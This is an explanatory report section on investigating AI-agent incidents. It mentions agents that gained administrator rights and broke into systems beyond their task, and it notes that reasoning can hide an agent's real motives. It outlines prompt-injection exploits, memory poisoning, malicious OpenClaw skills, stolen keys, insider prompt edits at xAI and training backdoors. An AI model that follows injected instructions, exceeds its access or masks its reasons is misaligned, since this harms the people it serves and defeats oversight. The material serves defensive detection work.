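Chain of thought is the only layer that bears directly on the agent's reasons, so investigators can't ignore it. In July it was very informative because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

But a model's reasoning can omit something that influenced its actions, or give a respectable reason in place of the real one. OpenAI has said that monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning, fell with GPT-6 Astra. Investigators therefore can't assume that other models' reasoning will reveal as much as the July agents' did.

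If the sales agent's reasoning mentions an instruction in the customer file, that is useful evidence because investigators can open the file and check. If the reasoning contains only an innocent explanation, that is weak evidence of innocence, and it becomes weaker as monitorability falls. In the example, the agent claimed that the account team needed a copy, so investigators should look for a request from the account team in the context and then ask the team.

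An explanation the agent gives after the event deserves even less weight. The model generates it afresh from whatever text the harness supplies, and may only be offering a plausible account of its own log. The TechRadar op-ed recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. CISA applies a similar rule to AI tools that help security teams sort alerts and investigate. It classes their output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events.

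According to the National Law Review, joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA advises developers to treat the text they monitor as possibly containing attacks on the monitor. The agencies also say that people should verify the key facts and that models from outside the suspect model's family should cross-check them. The outside investigation of the July intrusion, which took place before the agencies published this advice, would not have met the cross-checking condition, because one of the suspect models read most of the records.

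Keeping the reasoning is still worthwhile. Pustozerova and colleagues ask organisations to save all of it, partly because it can reveal attacks on the reasoning process.

### Who holds the records?

So far the company has held nearly everything except the model provider's own logs. That depends on how it deployed the agent. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, which can overlap:

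| Deployment | Who can see the model calls | Who can see the tool calls | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted by the company | Company and model provider | Company | Almost nothing, barring a leak |
| Embedded in a vendor's product | Vendor | Vendor, with a filtered view for the client | The vendor's general security record |
| Local, with a remote model | Model provider and local machine | Local machine | Connections to the model provider |
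| Fully local | Local machine | Local machine | Close to nothing |

The study covers what an outside observer could detect from public sources, and cloud-hosted agents look almost invisible to such an observer. But they can be the easiest for the company using them to investigate, because monitoring tools can save each session as a structured file with the agent's reasoning, inputs, outputs and exact tool calls. If that file is missing, the company may have few other records to check, because some model providers let business customers turn off logging of inputs and outputs. Customers may have good privacy reasons to do this, but it removes a copy that their own agent could not have tampered with.

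If the agent were part of a vendor's sales software, the company would depend on the vendor for much of the evidence. The company would still have the document store's log if it owned the store, but it could not see the model calls behind the upload. Only the vendor could compare what the same agent did for other clients. That comparison could be useful because, if the same upload occurred at twenty companies, a single dishonest employee at one of them would be an unlikely explanation.

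Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run on a developer's machine with direct access to the files there, while its model runs on Anthropic's servers. When an agent set up this way controls the screen, the screenshots, keystrokes and mouse actions stay on the client side. The crucial evidence may therefore be on one employee's laptop, and investigators need to secure it before anyone wipes or reuses the machine.

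Each reasoning step in this arrangement also creates a connection to a known provider. An expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called monitoring that traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". It is a good way to discover that an agent is running, perhaps one that nobody approved, but it would not have shown that the sales agent took a customer's file. Legitimate use is also so common that traffic stands out only when its volume or timing is unusual.

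A fully local agent has no provider or vendor, so the operator holds whatever records exist. If the operator is also the suspect, the first evidence may come from whoever received the agent's messages or suffered the damage. A software engineer interviewed for the study said that an agent on a consumer device leaves the same traces as a person using that device, because both use the same hardware, browser and connection.

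### When the log names the employee

The document store's entry in the example reads "A. Ruiz downloaded acme.pdf". The store did receive a request with her permissions, but the entry suggests that she took the file herself. An investigator who started with that log might question her before learning that an agent was involved.

The delegation problem is that a log may not identify both the agent that performed an action and the person it was working for. An agent often works with the permissions of the person who gave it the task, and the system it accesses may record only that person's name. A company can give the agent its own account, so that the log reads "sales-agent downloaded acme.pdf", but then the entry doesn't identify the person. If forty employees use the same agent, the entry could belong to any of their sessions.

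An "on behalf of" record keeps both names: "sales-agent, on behalf of A. Ruiz, downloaded acme.pdf". Ideally, it also identifies the session, so the investigator can find the right harness trace. In the example, the identity log held both names, but the document store kept only one. The information has to reach the system the agent acts on.

The record of who started a task can also be lost when one agent calls another. If Ruiz's agent gives part of the job to a second agent, which calls a third, each might record only the agent that called it. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore ask for a record of the full chain back to the person or agent that started the work, and of the identity used in each tool call. With those records, an investigator can distinguish an agent that got around an access control from one that somebody carelessly gave too much access. Agents shared a login to OpenAI's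 package server, so investigators could not use it to tell which agent had done what.

Even a perfect "on behalf of" record shows only whose authority the agent was using. To establish whether Ruiz asked for the upload, the investigator needs her actual request. A record of approvals also helps. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an agent that writes code exposing private data, which a person then approves and deploys. That agent had much less autonomy than one allowed to run such code unsupervised, which affects who is responsible. However, an approval doesn't prove that the person understood what they approved.

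Companies have to set up these identities before anything goes wrong. In slides for NIST's May workshop, Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at AWS, advised them to catalogue every non-human identity in advance, including execution roles, API keys, service accounts, delegation tokens and the chains of trust between services. Those chains are easy to overlook because they aren't visible from any single account.

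The joint federal guidance gives identity less attention than it deserves. Its monitoring practice names the model, harness, host and network layers but leaves out identity, as the TechRadar op-ed points out. The guidance does call for minimal access rights and for revoking any credentials an agent has reached, and ExecutiveGov notes that it refers to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. But the op-ed's criticism is right about monitoring, because an alert about identity-related calls finally led OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym agents, in the kind of evaluation that the guidance covers.

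### What has to be kept, and for how long

Pustozerova and colleagues propose 17 elements for an incident record. Besides messages, reasoning, identities and delegation, these include the origin of any outside data, everything the agent read or wrote, and all messages between agents. If the agent can write to its own memory, investigators need saved versions or a full copy of that memory, because its current contents may differ from what the agent read at the time.

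The record should show which tools the agent could use and which it used, how much autonomy its designers intended and how much it had during the incident, and which other agents it was meant to work with and which it called. If the sales agent had an upload tool that nobody expected it to use for contract questions, comparing the two lists of tools would reveal the mismatch immediately. The authors call the scheme preliminary. They designed it for attacks on agents, but they think its description of the agent could also be used when the AI itself caused the incident.

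The scheme includes the authentication tokens that the agent used, but anyone who stole the log could use the tokens that were still valid. It would be safer to record an identifier for each token and keep the token itself out of the log.

The joint guidance adds the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints from training, the test environment, and actions or tool calls that a control rejected. A rejected call may leave no trace in the system it targeted, so the harness could hold the only evidence of the attempt. A company that rents its model from a provider cannot save the weights itself, but it can record the exact version and ask the provider to preserve it.

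Logs are often deleted before anyone knows they matter. The TechRadar op-ed puts typical retention at 90 days and cites three long delays. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Only the Google case exceeds 90 days, but Australia would have had less than a week left to save its logs.

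CISA's baseline for federal agencies is longer, with logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, but according to Pustozerova and colleagues it does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. After a recent postponement, the relevant requirements will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Six months may also be too short to cover an attack that gradually plants false notes in an agent's memory.

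An organisation that keeps everything must protect it as well as store it. A complete trace of the sales agent's session, for example, would contain a second copy of the customer's file, which would need as much protection as the first. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop recognised this tension between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records and protecting the sensitive information in them. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest separating the evidence an organisation keeps from the smaller part it discloses in a report. They also warn that an attacker might cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential material.

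NIST's workshop report, IR 8621, describes how much of this is still missing. According to ExecutiveGov, participants called for telemetry from the reasoning layer, better management of non-human identities, common formats for documenting incidents and better ways to preserve evidence. They also wanted organisations to keep detailed records of the models, data sources, agents and outside suppliers they rely on. NIST plans to examine logging for AI incidents and may update its log-management guidance, but has set no deadlines.

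The participants also pointed out that model providers, cloud companies and other vendors may control the technical records, so customers need contracts that give them audit rights and require vendors to report incidents and supply evidence. If the sales agent had been part of a vendor's product, such a contract might have been the company's only way to find out why the agent uploaded the file.

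## What does an agent look like when an outside attacker controls it?

A hijacked agent usually starts with the job its user gave it. Then it reads something from outside the company, and its next actions serve an unrelated goal. In the invented trace below, an employee asks an accounts agent which invoices are due this week.

| Time | Entry in the harness trace | Does it fit the task? |
|---|---|---|
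| 09:14:05 | Lists the invoice folder | Yes |
| 09:14:09 | Opens an invoice; one paragraph asks for all suppliers' bank details "for verification" | Yes, but the paragraph is odd |
| 09:14:15 | Opens the suppliers' bank details | No |
| 09:14:21 | Emails them to an outside address | No |
| 09:14:26 | Answers: "Three invoices are due this week" | Yes |

The employee gets a correct answer and has no reason to suspect anything. The earliest sign is the odd paragraph, which a filter could catch before the agent acts on it. If the filter misses it, the next sign is the agent opening the bank details, six seconds before it emails them.

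Agents read things to decide what to do next, so a change of plan after reading something is not suspicious in itself. If the invoice had referred to payment terms in a contract, opening the contract would have been sensible. But bank details have no bearing on when an invoice is due. Pursuing a goal unrelated to its task also distinguishes the accounts agent from the agents that broke into Hugging Face, whose unauthorised actions served the test OpenAI had set them.

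### Prompt injection

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's mail and files, leak confidential data. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the sequence from Aim's account:

1. An email arrives from a stranger. It has no malicious attachment and reads like ordinary business.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about an internal matter, and Copilot retrieves the email along with company files.
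3. Copilot's answer contains a link to an image, and the link's address includes confidential text.
4. The employee's mail or chat program fetches the image automatically, which delivers the text to the attacker.

The employee would have seen at most a broken image. The request went through a Microsoft Teams service, so a network log would have recorded a connection to an address the company had good reason to trust.

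Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed an email that seemed to address a human reader. The earliest sign a defender could realistically have caught was therefore the link in step 3, since an image address should not contain text from a confidential file. The stranger's email among the retrieved documents would have been a weaker sign, because people often ask assistants about outside mail.

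Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in May 2025 and published it in June, with no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but it was a demonstration by researchers on a real product. It is good evidence of the traces such an attack would leave, but provides little information about how often attackers succeed.

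The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, another flaw researchers demonstrated in 2025, which left the victim even less evidence. An email with hidden instructions caused ChatGPT's research agent to search the user's inbox and send private data to an outside address. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the outgoing request might not appear in the user's browser or their company's records of its own machines. The company could still find the email in its mail system, but only OpenAI could see the agent act on it.

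An attacker can also make the agent publish the data on a site it already uses. *Threats to AI infrastructure*, by the security vendor Red Canary, describes an attack in which a coding agent read instructions in a public bug report on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and copied private material into a public repository there. Red Canary suggests checking whether text going into a public repository matches anything in a private one. This check doesn't require defenders to recognise the injected instructions or spot an unfamiliar destination.

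Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, ran a test that closely resembles the unexplained repository copy in the opening example. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, the target was an internal assistant that managed a company's code repositories and the systems that build its software. The testers convinced the assistant that it was part of an authorised security test and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository of their own. The assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories and pushed them to the outside account. GitHub was an approved domain, so a rule that only checked domains would not have flagged the push.

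The trace would still have contained several signs before the push. The best was probably the token, because a company can keep a list of the tokens it has issued and raise an alarm when its agent uses any other. The claim about an authorised test was also easy to check, since the security team should know which tests are under way, and that check may be worth automating. According to IT Brew's *How can IT pros keep agents from going rogue?*, researchers at the security firm Darktrace used the same pretext in separate work.

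Help Net Security does not explain how the testers' messages reached the assistant. If they came in a document or bug report, the trace would show the assistant starting an ordinary task and then departing from it. If the testers typed them into an employee's session, the trace would show no earlier task, and the orders would appear to come from the employee.

### Poisoned memory

When an attacker poisons an agent's memory, the agent can store a false note in one session and act on it in a later one, which may be about something else. An investigator who has only the later session's trace will find a memory read, rather than outside content, just before the behaviour changes.

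*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that weeks can pass between the planting of a false entry in an agent's memory and the harm it causes, with no detectable anomaly at either point. It also cites an attack called MINJA, which planted false entries in memory using only ordinary queries to the agent, with a 98.2% success rate. That rate does not measure how often the entries later caused harm.

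The earliest sign is the write to the agent's memory. Nobody could tell from the wording alone whether a note such as "invoices over £10,000 need a second approval" is true. But if the harness records that the note came from a supplier's email and not from the company's finance policy, someone can question it before the agent uses it. Without that record, the first visible sign may be the harmful action.

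The survey's warning is probably too pessimistic for the fixed instruction files that some agents load at the start of every session. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, has two such files, SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. Users extend OpenClaw with downloadable packages called skills, and VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes one whose installer adds lines to both files. The skill's author presents it as a harmless experiment in spreading ideas among agents, but the added lines affect every later session, and deleting the skill may not remove them.

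Agents have no reason to edit their standing instructions during most tasks, so an alert on any change to these files should be easy to run and go off fairly rarely. It would go off more often for users who let their agents revise the files. If strange behaviour continues after someone has removed a suspect skill, the instruction files are an obvious place to look.

Repeated behavior across sessions can also be a sign of poisoned instructions. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a test in which the testers exploited an access flaw to put a malicious prompt in a user's profile. The agent then emailed private data to the testers every time that user logged in. An investigator comparing several sessions would find the same email after each login, whatever the user then asked for. The earliest sign would have been the change to the profile, particularly if the log showed that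 someone other than its owner had made it.

In another OpenClaw skill, VirusTotal found instructions for agents to contact an outside server every four hours for updates and new instructions. Contact at regular intervals is easy to see in a network log, but plenty of legitimate software checks for updates the same way. The agent's trace is more telling because it shows that no user asked for those sessions.

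### Malicious tools and packages

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported in early February that VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds of them. Some of those were just carelessly written, but others were clearly hostile, including all 314 it had analysed from one publisher.

One of that publisher's skills supposedly provided financial data. Its setup instructions had the user download and run another program. No antivirus engine flagged the skill itself, which contained almost no code. Sixteen engines flagged the program Mac users were directed to as malicious, and further analysis identified it as a known password and cryptocurrency stealer.

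The classic indicators therefore missed the entry but detected the next stage. The earliest sign was that the setup step called for an unrelated program from a stranger's account, which a skill that looks up share prices should not need. A defender who waited for the antivirus alert would have depended on someone having already seen that program.

Other skills did what they advertised but also tried to give outsiders secrets or access to the machine. One, which VirusTotal regards as a proof of concept, displayed the weather in London and then tried to add a stranger's login key to the machine. Another fetched a forecast and sent the user's file of secret keys to an outside address. A third looked up prediction-market odds but also gave an outsider a live command line, which could stay open after the agent had finished.

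In each of these cases, the harness trace might show only a successful call to a weather or odds tool, because the harness records the request and the result but not necessarily everything the tool's code does in between. The host log is the better record because it could show the weather tool writing to the list of permitted login keys, which no weather tool needs to do.

ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, responded by scanning published skills, and some attackers adapted. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found five malicious skills between February and May 2026 that the marketplace had not blocked. One used an oversized file to avoid inspection. Another security firm had exposed that skill in March, but in mid-May users could still download it, and the scanners showed it as clean. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined, so we can't calculate a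 miss rate from these five.

One of the five posed as an adviser on banks and brokerages. Before answering a question, it fetched a list of products from its publisher's site, then recommended them with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. A malware scanner would have found little because the harm was in the advice.

Unit 42 recommends comparing a skill's outside connections with its documentation and treating any undocumented destination as a sign of risk. This check would help detect a weather skill that sends secrets to an undocumented server. It might not have helped here, because the skill's instruction file named the publisher's site. With a skill like this, a reviewer has to ask why its advice always includes a referral link.

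Attackers can also tamper with a tool that users have good reason to trust. In July 2025, someone used an access token with broader rights than it needed to add malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. The next release automatically included the code. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* quotes an instruction in the code telling the agent to wipe the system and delete cloud resources. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that a syntax error stopped the code from running.

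Daily Security Review, a minor outlet, dates the change to 13 July, the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July. If those dates are right, the earliest sign was in a public code repository for ten days, where customers could hardly have been expected to find it. Their first sign was the version number, 1.84.0, and AWS published a hash that identified the release. A hash is useful here because every customer receives the same file, whereas an attacker can reword an injected email for each victim.

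If the code had worked, a customer's host log would have shown an AI agent starting while no user was at the keyboard, with permission to use every tool without asking. For this reason, Red Canary recommends watching how AI programs start other programs. It also describes the 2025 s1ngularity attack, in which malicious software packages directed victims' own AI tools to search for cryptocurrency wallets and stored passwords. The visible sign was an AI tool reading one credential store after another.

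### Stolen credentials

When a thief uses an agent's key, such as one belonging to a company's build agent, the access log attributes the thief's actions to the agent, but the harness trace has no record of them.

| Time | Access log for the build agent's key | Build agent's trace |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Reads the website repository | Reads the website repository |
| 10:05 | Pushes a change to the website | Pushes a change to the website |
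| 13:40 | Checks which account the key belongs to | No session |
| 13:41 | Lists every private repository | No session |

The 13:40 entry is the first sign that someone is using the key without the agent. The first use of a stolen key may be a small test that does no damage, because thieves need to know whether the key still works. Google's researchers found a criminal server with a dashboard for organising and validating more than 23,800 stolen secrets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. A company that compares the two records promptly could revoke the key before the thief returns.

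An action missing from the agent's traces doesn't prove that someone stole its key. A colleague's script may share the key, or the harness may have lost a trace. Giving each agent its own key rules out sharing, and a record of completed sessions helps identify lost traces. Without those precautions, a company would have to find every legitimate user of the key before it could trust the comparison.

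The comparison is still more dependable than checking where a login came from. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers broke into a company's cloud systems and worked from there, so their traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate. A stolen key used from inside the company would also pass an address check, but the agent's trace would still have a gap.

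The theft of a key often leaves earlier evidence on the machine that held it. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM, a popular gateway that connects applications to many AI providers, used Trivy in its automated build. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the tampered copy of Trivy stole the token LiteLLM's developers used to publish new versions, and that the thieves released two malicious versions under LiteLLM's name.

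On any machine that installed one of the two compromised LiteLLM versions, malicious code searched settings and configuration files for cloud and AI service credentials. Once the compromise was public, defenders could recognize it by the version number. Before that, they would have had to notice the search. LiteLLM needs AI keys to work, so seeing it read them would not have been alarming. But in one of the two versions, the malicious code ran whenever any Python program started, and it would have been much more suspicious to see a program that never used LiteLLM reading AI keys.

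The evidence that TeamPCP took AI credentials grew stronger over the year. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that TeamPCP had stolen cloud keys and GitHub tokens and made money from them by partnering with extortionists. It said the LiteLLM compromise could also expose AI keys. Trend Micro judged that the campaign had not specifically targeted AI infrastructure. By September, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Google had seen TeamPCP collect credentials for AI tools and sell them to other criminals. TeamPCP may have taken AI keys incidentally at first and later made them part of its business.

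A buyer may use such a key long after the theft and for an unrelated purpose. SiliconANGLE reported that in April a different attacker used an exposed GitHub token to start costly AI computing machines at a victim's expense. The victim might notice the bill first, and tracing it back to the leak would require records from before anyone knew something was wrong.

TeamPCP's later malware also hid files in folders named .claude and .cursor, where AI coding tools keep their settings. A new file there is worth checking, but coding tools routinely create such files themselves, which is presumably why the group chose those folders.

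### Signs that harmless work also produces

Many recommended signs of a hijacked agent are also common in ordinary work. Mandiant advises security teams to look for illogical sequences of tool calls, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. But an agent that looks up a customer and sends an invoice produces the same sequence. The sequence is suspicious only when the data doesn't belong in the message or the recipient isn't entitled to it.

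| Sign | Harmless explanation | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New destination | New supplier or hosting service | Nobody at the company recognises the receiving account |
| Unusual volume | Backup, migration or a stuck loop | The task did not need the data that left |
| Agent starts a command line | Running software tests | The command reads stored passwords |
| Document contains instructions | It is a manual | The agent follows an instruction foreign to its task |

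Call volume is especially easy to misread. In a Mandiant case recounted by Help Net Security, an accounting agent made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. The agent was stuck in a runaway loop, and no attacker was involved. Copying the repositories in Mandiant's other case could have taken far fewer calls and done more lasting damage.

Alerting on every new destination can cause false alarms and miss real attacks. Companies regularly add suppliers and services, so most of these alerts will come from normal business. The attacks described above did not need a new destination. EchoLeak used a Microsoft service and Mandiant's testers used GitHub, so it helps to record the account that receives the data as well as the domain.

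Red Canary recommends combining several weak signals before raising an alarm, which is sound advice if the signals have different causes. A company that changes its backup provider will see both a new destination and an unusual volume of data on the same night, so the second signal adds little to the first. An odd paragraph in a document followed by an agent action that matches it is much stronger evidence, because a harmless explanation would also have to account for the match.

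### How well detectors find hijacked sessions

In *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of recorded agent sessions, a simple detector based on obvious signs caught only 55.4% of the attacks, even though it had a list of suspicious keywords and information on which recipients were outside the organisation. It also raised false alarms on 10.5% of the harmless sessions.

The false-alarm rate was 11.6% on harmless sessions built to resemble attacks, which seems close to the ordinary rate. Only 9.9% of those sessions involved an outside recipient, so this detector would have many more chances to raise a false alarm at a company whose agents write to customers all day.

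The detector also flagged 18.7% of failed attacks, in which the agent read malicious text but did not follow it. These alarms are partly useful, because someone did try to hijack the agent and other agents may read the same text, but this agent was not hijacked. Telling a failed attack from a successful one requires checking what the agent did after reading the text.

*DriftNet* (2026) tests a more capable detector that reads the whole sequence of steps in a session, judges whether an attack occurred, and tries to locate the affected steps. On 1,722 test sessions, it missed 12 attacks and raised 14 false alarms. Across areas of work, the detection rate was lowest for banking, at 95.5%, and the false-alarm rate was highest for web tasks, at 3.9%.

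In 11 of the 12 misses, the hijacked agent acted inside the organisation, for example by freezing a card, moving an email to a folder or running a test, and sent no data to a stranger. In 9 of the 12, the content that was supposed to contain the injection had no readable instruction in it. Some of these may be flaws in the test data, since a human analyst would also struggle to find an attack there. But the internal actions point to a gap in detection, because freezing a card can harm a customer and looks like routine bank work on its own.

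These rates come from fixed sets of recorded sessions, so they do not show how well the detectors would work against an attacker who reacts to them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) explicitly assumes an attacker who does not adapt and has no access to the detector. It also scores each session only after the session has ended, so detecting a hijacking counts as a success even if the attacker has already taken the data.

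The study compares detectors that use different parts of the trace. Some use little more than the tool names, the number of arguments in each call and the length of each result. Others also use the text, including the injected instructions. The attacker chooses the wording and length of those instructions but has less control over the agent's subsequent actions, which depend on the attack's goal. However the attacker phrases a request for the suppliers' bank details, the agent still has to open the file and send it somewhere.

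This gives some reason to expect detectors that watch actions to work better against attackers who adapt than detectors that read content, though the study did not test this. Attackers have already adapted to detectors that read content. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier, and the oversized OpenClaw skill got past the marketplace's scanners. SiliconANGLE reports that some recent malware includes extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that an AI scanner will refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code below. If a scanner refuses to read a file, a person should therefore inspect it.

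## What does it look like when a trusted insider misuses or alters an agent?

An employee can ask the company's agent to do something the employee is not allowed to do, without having to hide the instructions in an email or an invoice. The session record will contain the request. An administrator can rewrite the agent's standing instructions, widen its permissions or turn off its logs, which leaves traces in the change records. People who work on a model's training can alter the model itself. The only evidence may then be in the training data and the finished model, where investigators are least likely to find it.

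### Directing an agent to do something forbidden

Suppose a developer who was leaving for a competitor ordered the repository copy in the opening example. The trace might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry in the harness trace | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 17:42 | Developer asks which repositories the agent can read | Wants to know what it can help with |
| 17:45 | Developer asks whether anyone reviews what it pushes | Worries about pushing a mistake |
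| 17:51 | Developer asks for a copy of an unreleased product's code in an outside account; agent declines | Did not know the rule |
| 17:53 | Developer calls the copy an approved backup; agent pushes the code | The backup exists |

The request at 17:51 is the most useful sign. Unlike a prompt injection, it came from the user, before the agent had read anything from outside. It also specified the code and the destination. If the developer had asked only for a backup and the agent had picked a stranger's account, the request would not explain the harm.

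The two earlier questions are weak evidence because new users often ask what an agent can do and who checks its work. A new justification after a refusal is stronger evidence, and investigators can check whether anyone approved a backup.

None of this proves that the developer typed the requests. Someone who had taken over the developer's session would leave the same trace, so investigators also need to check which device the session came from. A careful insider might also spread the job over several days in small, ordinary-looking requests. To find that pattern, investigators would need to review one person's sessions together, which requires good delegation records.

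An earlier sign is an agent with wider access than the job needs, especially if the user recently asked for it. People often grant broad access to save time, which probably explains an agent that can reach every repository. Access to one extra repository is worth asking about if the repository is unrelated to the developer's work and the access was granted the week before the copy.

Employees can also misuse agents that their company never approved. DTEX's *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration* describes agents that run on a work computer and receive instructions through personal messaging apps such as Telegram, which can carry files past a company's usual controls. DTEX sells software for monitoring employees' computers, so this is a vendor's view, and the advisory gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

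Most of DTEX's signs, such as installation commands, connections to model providers and bursts of activity with nobody at the keyboard, show only that an agent is running. Two others reveal more about misuse. The first is someone giving an agent access to a sensitive folder. Some agents run in a container, a closed-off environment that normally cannot see the rest of the computer. Such an agent can't read the folder until someone connects it to the container, and the computer can record each step. If a marketing employee connects a payroll folder, the company can ask why before any file leaves. The second is the full text of an instruction sent to the agent through a messaging app, which the computer may also record.

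DTEX acknowledges that its broader searches raise more false alarms and that an attacker using a compromised account could make the same preparations as an insider. In its tests, DTEX also found, unexpectedly, that agents in containers sometimes left clearer evidence than agents installed directly, because the programs that manage a container run outside it.

### Changing instructions, permissions or logs

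Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how people notice a change to a model's instructions. Both involved the system prompt of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is the standing text that a developer gives a model before every conversation. An agent's standing instructions work the same way, so a similar edit could change its actions as well as its answers.

In February 2025, users of the social network X read Grok's system prompt, which xAI had left open to them, and found a new line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who used to work at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reverted it once people pointed it out. He did not name the employee. eWeek adds that code reviewers had missed the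 change, and that the employee had seen negative posts and "thought it would help".

On that account, the employee was trying to help the company, which puts the case close to malfunction. US government definitions of insider risk do not depend on intent. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) explains that an insider can do harm "wittingly or unwittingly" and still count as an insider risk. The evidence available to an investigator is much the same whatever the insider intended, since an edit that skips approval looks identical in the change record.

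The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) gives examples where users had asked about a baseball player's performance and a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a reporter at *The New York Times*, documented the pattern the same day, and other news outlets confirmed it.

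xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a monitoring team to work around the clock.

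The public detected both changes before xAI announced them, the February one from the text of the prompt and the May one from Grok's answers. The May edit was easy to notice because it affected conversations about almost anything. But an instruction that applied only to one customer's contracts might go unnoticed for months if nobody compared the prompt in use with the approved version.

xAI has said much less about who made the May change. It named nobody and gave no technical details. The promised controls on employees suggest that an employee was responsible, but someone using a stolen employee account could presumably have made the same edit. Grok itself blamed "some rogue employee", but only after its maker's statement, so this adds nothing to the case. Some of its earlier replies were more useful. Before xAI's explanation, Grok had told users that it had instructions to treat the genocide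 claim as real, and anyone with access to the prompt could have checked that.

A company can make such changes easier to trace by keeping an agent's instructions in a version-control system, which records who made each edit, when, and who approved it. The harness can also hash the instructions at the start of each session and compare the result with the hash of the approved version. A mismatch would reveal an edit that bypassed review, even if the agent's behaviour still seemed normal. The comparison would not have caught February's edit if, as Babuschkin's account suggests, it went through review without anyone noticing the problem.

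Investigators should also compare disabled logs and unexplained permissions with approved changes. A gap in the logs hides what happened during it, but a separate record of configuration changes may show which account turned logging off. Staff sometimes turn logging off to save money or fix a slow system. A gap that opens ten minutes before a large transfer and closes ten minutes after it is harder to explain. A new permission with no matching request is suspicious for the same reason, as is the removal of other people's access. One of the older cases that Pistillo and colleagues cite involved a San Francisco network engineer who denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network.

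An administrator's name on a change is no longer strong evidence that a person made it. Investigators should also check whether an agent could have gained administrator rights, as the July agents did.

A prompt's edit history can also miss the cause of a change in behaviour. The Decoder reports that in April 2025 tests, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suggests xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted its outputs in some other way. Such a change could have been ordinary, authorised work, but the edit history would not have shown it.

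### Disrupting a training run

The best-known case of an insider interfering with training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in 2024. The company accused an intern of tampering with code to disrupt model training for a research project. TechNode (2024) dates the alleged tampering to June and July and the intern's dismissal to August.

The incident became public in October, when posts on Chinese social media claimed enormous damage. ByteDance confirmed that it had fired the intern but called reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars, involving 8,000 graphics processors, "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). It said its commercial projects and large AI models were unaffected. In November it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

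In the public statements the press reported, ByteDance did not explain how it noticed the disruption or traced it to the intern. The visible effect was presumably wasted computing time, since legal experts told the Chinese press that the claim matched direct losses of that kind. Such waste looks like a malfunction at first, because bugs and faulty hardware also make training runs fail. The company would have needed further evidence to suspect a person, such as failures that followed changes from one account or stopped when that account lost access.

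Unverified posts claimed that the intern attended meetings about the damage while pretending to know nothing. If that is true, the intern could hear what the investigators had found. A company that suspects sabotage should limit who attends such meetings and preserve the code history before discussing its suspicions widely.

According to Chen (2024), in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, ByteDance said in a disciplinary notice that the intern was motivated by dissatisfaction with resource allocation, but the intern repeatedly denied any wrongdoing. ByteDance's account is an allegation by one party to a lawsuit.

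### Backdoors and hidden loyalties

Someone who tampers with training can aim for a backdoored model, which works well almost all the time but misbehaves when a trigger appears. The trigger may be a strange phrase or something as ordinary as the current year appearing in the model's instructions. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that backdoored models can pass standard safety tests because the tests may never include the trigger.

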